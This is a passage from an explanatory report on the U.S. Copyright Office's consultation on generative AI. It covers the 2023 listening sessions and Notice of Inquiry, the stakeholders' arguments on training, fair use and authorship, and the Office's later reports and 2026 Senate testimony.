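In June 2023 the Office knew of fewer than 100 claims involving generative AI. Perlmutter said that by 21 April 2026 it had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that incorporated AI-generated material and followed the guidance (Schliep, 2026, *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*). Three weeks later she gave the Senate a figure of more than 7,000 claims. Both figures are rounded minimums, so the difference between them is a poor measure of how fast the number was growing.

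The totals show that using AI does not bar a work from registration and that thousands of applicants have completed the disclaimer. They are much weaker evidence of how many applicants comply. The Office registers more than 400,000 claims a year, so 7,000 in just over three years is roughly half of one per cent. The share may be low partly because some applicants concealed their use of AI, but many authors may have used it only for ideas or minor edits, which they need not disclose, and others may not have registered their AI-assisted works.

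The totals also don't measure how much protection the owners received. A long novel with one AI illustration counts the same as a book of AI images in which the owner can claim only the arrangement. Perlmutter did not say how many applicants disclosed AI-generated material and were refused, so the figures can't establish an approval rate.

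## The listening sessions and the Notice of Inquiry

The Office began its public consultation in April 2023, a month after it issued the registration guidance. Nearly 90 people spoke at four online listening sessions over six weeks, and the Office drew on their remarks to write the 34 questions in its August notice. It then received more than 10,000 written comments, which it used in its reports on digital replicas, copyrightability and AI training.

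### Four sessions for four kinds of work

The first session, on 19 April, covered literary works, including journalism and software. Later sessions covered visual arts (2 May), audiovisual works, including video games (17 May), and music and sound recordings (31 May). These divisions roughly match the categories in the Copyright Act, which treats a computer program as a literary work, so novelists shared a session with software companies. The divisions also suited the subject because generative AI affects each trade differently. A novelist may lose readers to cheap AI-generated books, while a singer may worry more about a system that imitates her voice.

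Speakers had three minutes each for an opening statement, and the Office's staff then led a discussion. Over 4,100 people tuned in, a record for the Office, according to *The Copyright Office Hears from Stakeholders on Important Issues with AI* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023).

At the literary session, Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild, which represents professional writers, presented a survey of about 1,700 authors (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Literary Works, Including Software, Listening Session*, 2023). About a quarter of the authors used AI in their writing, but only seven had let it produce half or more of a work. Some who wrote marketing and web copy had already lost clients to AI, and one reported losing 75 per cent of her income. The Guild supported the Office's refusal to protect AI-generated text because it expected that copyright in such text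 would encourage publishers to replace writers.

Edward Hasbrouck, an independent journalist who spoke for the National Writers Union, objected that AI companies could use his articles to generate fake news and propaganda. He wanted Congress to strengthen moral rights, which let authors claim credit for their work and object to harmful uses of it. He also complained that the Office offered no affordable way to register most web content, even though AI developers could copy it more easily than anything else.

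Software companies had a different complaint. Jule Sigall of Microsoft expected the March guidance to cause problems for software. Programmers using GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as they type, often can't separate their own lines from the AI's, Sigall said. Yet nearly all of them consider themselves the finished program's authors, and they rely on that authorship when they release it under an open-source licence. Such a licence sets conditions on the use of copyrighted code, so it may be unenforceable for any part that has no human author.

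Visual artists feared that AI systems would imitate their styles, which copyright generally does not protect. At the earlier literary session, Sy Damle, a lawyer for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had responded to a related complaint that AI systems reproduce the works in their training data. He cited researchers who tried to make an image generator reproduce 350,000 of its training images and succeeded with about 100 of them, or 0.03 per cent. This is useful evidence that close copies were rare, but it does not address the artists' complaint about style, since a picture can imitate an illustrator's style without matching any single work.

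Hollywood's screenwriters had been on strike for two weeks when the audiovisual session took place. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in August that the studios disagreed with the writers' and actors' unions over generative AI. Writers and actors on a film usually do not own its copyright, so they may need a contract or some other legal right to control how AI companies use their work.

The main dispute at the music session was whether training on artists' works without a licence infringes copyright, according to Wilson and West in *The U.S. Copyright Office Sessions*. Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Holds Listening Session on Copyright Issues in AI-Generated Music* (2023) reports that several speakers also raised artists' rights in their voices and identities. Copyright gives singers little protection against vocal imitation, because under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act the owner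 of a sound recording can't stop someone from making a new recording that merely imitates it.

The human authorship requirement can prevent royalty payments. In an early example from music, the Office told the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes streaming royalties to songwriters and music publishers, on 20 April 2023 not to pay royalties for AI-generated music.

### The argument over training

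Perlmutter observed at the last session that participants disagreed about whether training could be fair use. Courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character.

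Both sides at the literary session relied on the Google Books case, in which a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search service. Matthew Sag, a law professor, called the copying needed to collect training data a classic "non-expressive use" because a computer analyses the works without presenting their expression to readers. Sigall argued that models capture facts, ideas and the relationships between them, none of which copyright protects.

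Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance replied that Google had not copied books to make new books. He argued that AI developers use the expression in existing works to produce competing ones, and that they copy the works in full before any output appears. He added that Google had no licensing market to damage, whereas AI developers could already buy licences for training material. His point about competition is stronger than his licensing argument, which is partly circular because an owner is entitled to charge for training only if the law requires permission.

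Sag accepted that large models can memorise training material well enough to produce infringing copies. He proposed that the Office publish best practices for avoiding this, such as removing duplicates from the training data. These practices would reduce infringing outputs but would not satisfy writers who object to the training itself.

Participants disagreed just as sharply about consent. In a second Authors Guild survey, close to 90 per cent of almost 6,000 respondents thought authors should be paid when their work is used to train AI. The Guild sent the survey to more than 200,000 writers, so those who replied may have felt more strongly than the rest. Rasenberger wanted collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates and collects payment for many authors, and a right for individual writers to opt out. Terry Hart of the Association of American Publishers also favoured licensing.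 Damle said even collective licensing could not work, because language models train on "essentially the entire volume of the written word".

Among the public-interest groups, Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work, thought training would generally be lawful. Jonathan Band, representing library associations, pointed out that website owners could already opt out through settings that tell automated crawlers to stay away. Kupferschmid answered with a *Washington Post* analysis, published that day, that found a notorious pirate e-book site among the sources of a Google training dataset. Authors can't change the settings on a pirate site, so Band's solution works much better for material on their own websites than for pirated copies of their books.

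Hart and Band agreed that it was too early for Congress to rewrite copyright law, though presumably for opposite reasons, since publishers expected existing law to support licensing and libraries expected it to permit training.

### What the Office asked

The notice of inquiry of 30 August 2023 covered four issues: training AI models on copyrighted works, the copyrightability of AI-generated material, liability for infringing outputs, and the imitation of a person's identity or style. The Office grouped its questions as follows:

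| Group | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1–5 | Benefits and risks, foreign law, the need for legislation |
| Training | 6–14 | Sources of data, fair use, consent, licensing |
| Transparency and recordkeeping | 15–17 | Records of training material, notice to owners |
| Copyrightability | 18–21 | Authorship, possible new rights in AI-generated material |
| Infringement | 22–27 | Similarity, proof of copying, liability |
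| Labelling | 28–29 | Marking and detecting AI-generated material |
| Additional questions | 30–34 | Likeness, voice, artistic style, anything omitted |

Of the 32 sub-questions, 27 concerned training or records of it. Commenters could answer as many questions as they liked, but the Office asked them to give the factual, legal or policy basis for each answer and to say whether the answer applied only to certain industries.

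In question 8.5, the Office asked how to measure harm under the fourth fair use factor. A court could consider whether an AI system's outputs compete with a particular work, with all the works of the same author, or with the general class of works. Suppose a company trains a model on a novelist's detective stories. On the narrowest measure, she would have to show that the outputs compete with one of those stories. On the widest, a court could also count sales she loses to a flood of AI-generated detective stories, even if none resembles hers. If Damle was right that outputs rarely resemble a particular training work, the choice of measure could decide many cases.

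Question 9 asked whether developers should need the owner's permission before training on a work (opt-in) or be allowed to train on it unless the owner objects (opt-out). The Office also asked about practical details, such as whether the rule should cover only commercial training, how an owner would object, and what remedy should follow if a developer ignored the objection. It gave the example of EU law, which allows computer analysis of copyrighted works for any purpose unless the owner has reserved that right, and has a separate exception for scientific research.

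In sub-question 9.5, the Office asked whether creators who do not own the copyright in their work should have their own right to object to its use in AI training. If only copyright owners can consent, a studio could license a screenwriter's scripts for training against the writer's wishes.

In question 18, the Office asked whether someone could become the author of AI-generated material by choosing the training data or writing a series of prompts, although it had already rejected repeated prompting in a footnote to its March guidance. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had argued at the literary session that the guidance underestimated how much people contribute. He suggested that applicants could supply the original output, or the prompt, model and random seed needed to reproduce it, so that the Office could compare it with the finished work. This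 might be a good test of how much someone had edited the output, but it wouldn't show whether writing the prompts was itself authorship.

The questions on infringement concerned AI output that is too close to an existing work. For example, a user of a story-writing app built on another firm's model might get a passage from a copyrighted novel. The Office asked in question 25 whether the model's developer, the app's developer, the user or someone else should be liable. It asked in question 24 how a copyright owner could prove copying if the model's developer had kept no records of its training material.

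### Who responded

The Office originally set deadlines of 18 October 2023 for comments and 15 November for replies, then extended them to 30 October and 6 December. It received over 10,000 comments in all, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence Study*. They came from all 50 states and 67 countries. The Office later listed authors, performers, publishers, technology companies, libraries, sports leagues and a class of middle school students among the commenters.

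This was a large response to a technical legal inquiry, but the comments are not a representative sample of public opinion, because people chose whether to write in and those with a job or a business at stake had the most reason to do so. Some comments also represented many more people than others. Copyright Alliance (2023) told the Office that it represented the copyright interests of over 2 million individual creators, yet its submission counts no more in the total than a letter from one illustrator. The total also includes replies, so an organisation that wrote in both rounds is counted twice.

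The Office had asked for evidence and arguments, and a single comment could be valuable for either. For example, the Office gave a reasoned answer in its copyrightability report to Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag's argument about detailed prompts. The merit of that argument did not depend on how many other commenters agreed.

### What the Office did with the answers

The Office began its report with digital replicas, the issue it had listed last. These are AI-generated videos, images or recordings that realistically but falsely depict a person. Perlmutter later told the Senate that the Office had found an urgent need for federal protection. Part 1, published on 31 July 2024, recommended a right for everyone, famous or not, against the knowing distribution of unauthorised replicas. The right would include allowances for free speech, a safe harbour from liability for online services and limits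 on transferring it to others. The limits on transfer could matter to an actor whose employer wants permanent control of their digital replica.

Congress has not yet created the right. When Perlmutter testified in May 2026, the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas, was before both chambers. She listed digital replicas among the issues ready for legislation. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that she agreed with a senator that misuse of people's likenesses was harming them "every day".

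The proposal would do little for the illustrators who had complained about imitation of their style. A picture in an illustrator's style does not depict the illustrator, so it is not a digital replica.

Part 2, on copyrightability, followed in January 2025 and maintained the Office's position on prompts. The Office released Part 3, on training, as a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025, the day before the administration tried to dismiss Perlmutter. It said it released the text early because of congressional inquiries and stakeholder interest.

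The Office's main finding was that training is likely to be fair use in some circumstances and not in others, depending on facts such as which works the developer used, where it got them, what the model is for and what safeguards limit its outputs. Neither side at the listening sessions got what it wanted. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes the Office as accepting that training a general-purpose model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". But that concerns only the first fair use factor, and a transformative use can still be unfair.

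On question 8.5, the Office was willing to consider the widest measure of harm. It reasoned that AI-generated works could harm creators by flooding the market, even when no output is substantially similar to a particular original, and it counted imitation of an author's style as a possible market harm. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) pointed out that this theory of "market dilution" does not appear in the Copyright Act and that no controlling decision has clearly adopted it. If courts do adopt it, developers will find fair use much harder to establish.

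The Office recommended letting voluntary licensing develop before the government intervened. If the market failed in a particular area, the Office suggested considering extended collective licensing, under which an organisation can license works across a whole sector, including works whose owners never joined it. The Office was warier of compulsory licensing, which removes the owner's power to refuse.

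Perlmutter took a similar position at the May 2026 hearing, telling senators that legislation on training might be premature while fair use could still handle the issues. Thom Tillis, who had pressed the Office to act in 2022 and now chaired the subcommittee, was uneasy about waiting for the courts. The courts already have many cases on generative AI. The Office cited seven as examples in August 2023, and about forty were pending by May 2025, according to Copyright Alliance's *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Report on Generative AI Training*. Harfield (2026) reported in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* that copyright owners and others filed eight more AI copyright suits in that month alone.

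The April 2023 arguments have also appeared in litigation. In an October brief supporting the plaintiffs in the New York litigation against OpenAI, Copyright Alliance (2026) again distinguished Google Books. It also argued that licensing markets for AI training exist and that the knowing use of pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

The Office had not published the final version of its training report by August 2026, when it still promised one on its website without substantive changes, and none was known by early December. The delay mainly affects the report's influence. Lowenstein Sandler expects a formally published version to carry persuasive weight with judges and Congress, though it would bind neither.

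Of the four questions, the Office has done the least to answer who is liable for infringing outputs. In January 2025, it said that a later part of its report would cover the "allocation of any liability" along with training and licensing. The pre-publication report treats a model's ability to memorise and reproduce protected material as a potential infringement. But Perlmutter's summary for the Senate included no conclusion on how to divide responsibility among model developers, app developers and users. The Copyright Alliance described the training report as the third of four, whereas the law firm Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* called it the culmination of the series. No fourth part was known by early December.

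The Supreme Court has since narrowed contributory infringement, the doctrine that makes one party liable for helping another to infringe. The case, *Cox v. Sony* (2026), concerned an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music. Perlmutter told senators that the decision had left "a bit of a hole in the law". The ruling probably makes it harder to hold an AI developer responsible for what its users generate, so some of the answers the Office received to question 25 in 2023 may be out of date.
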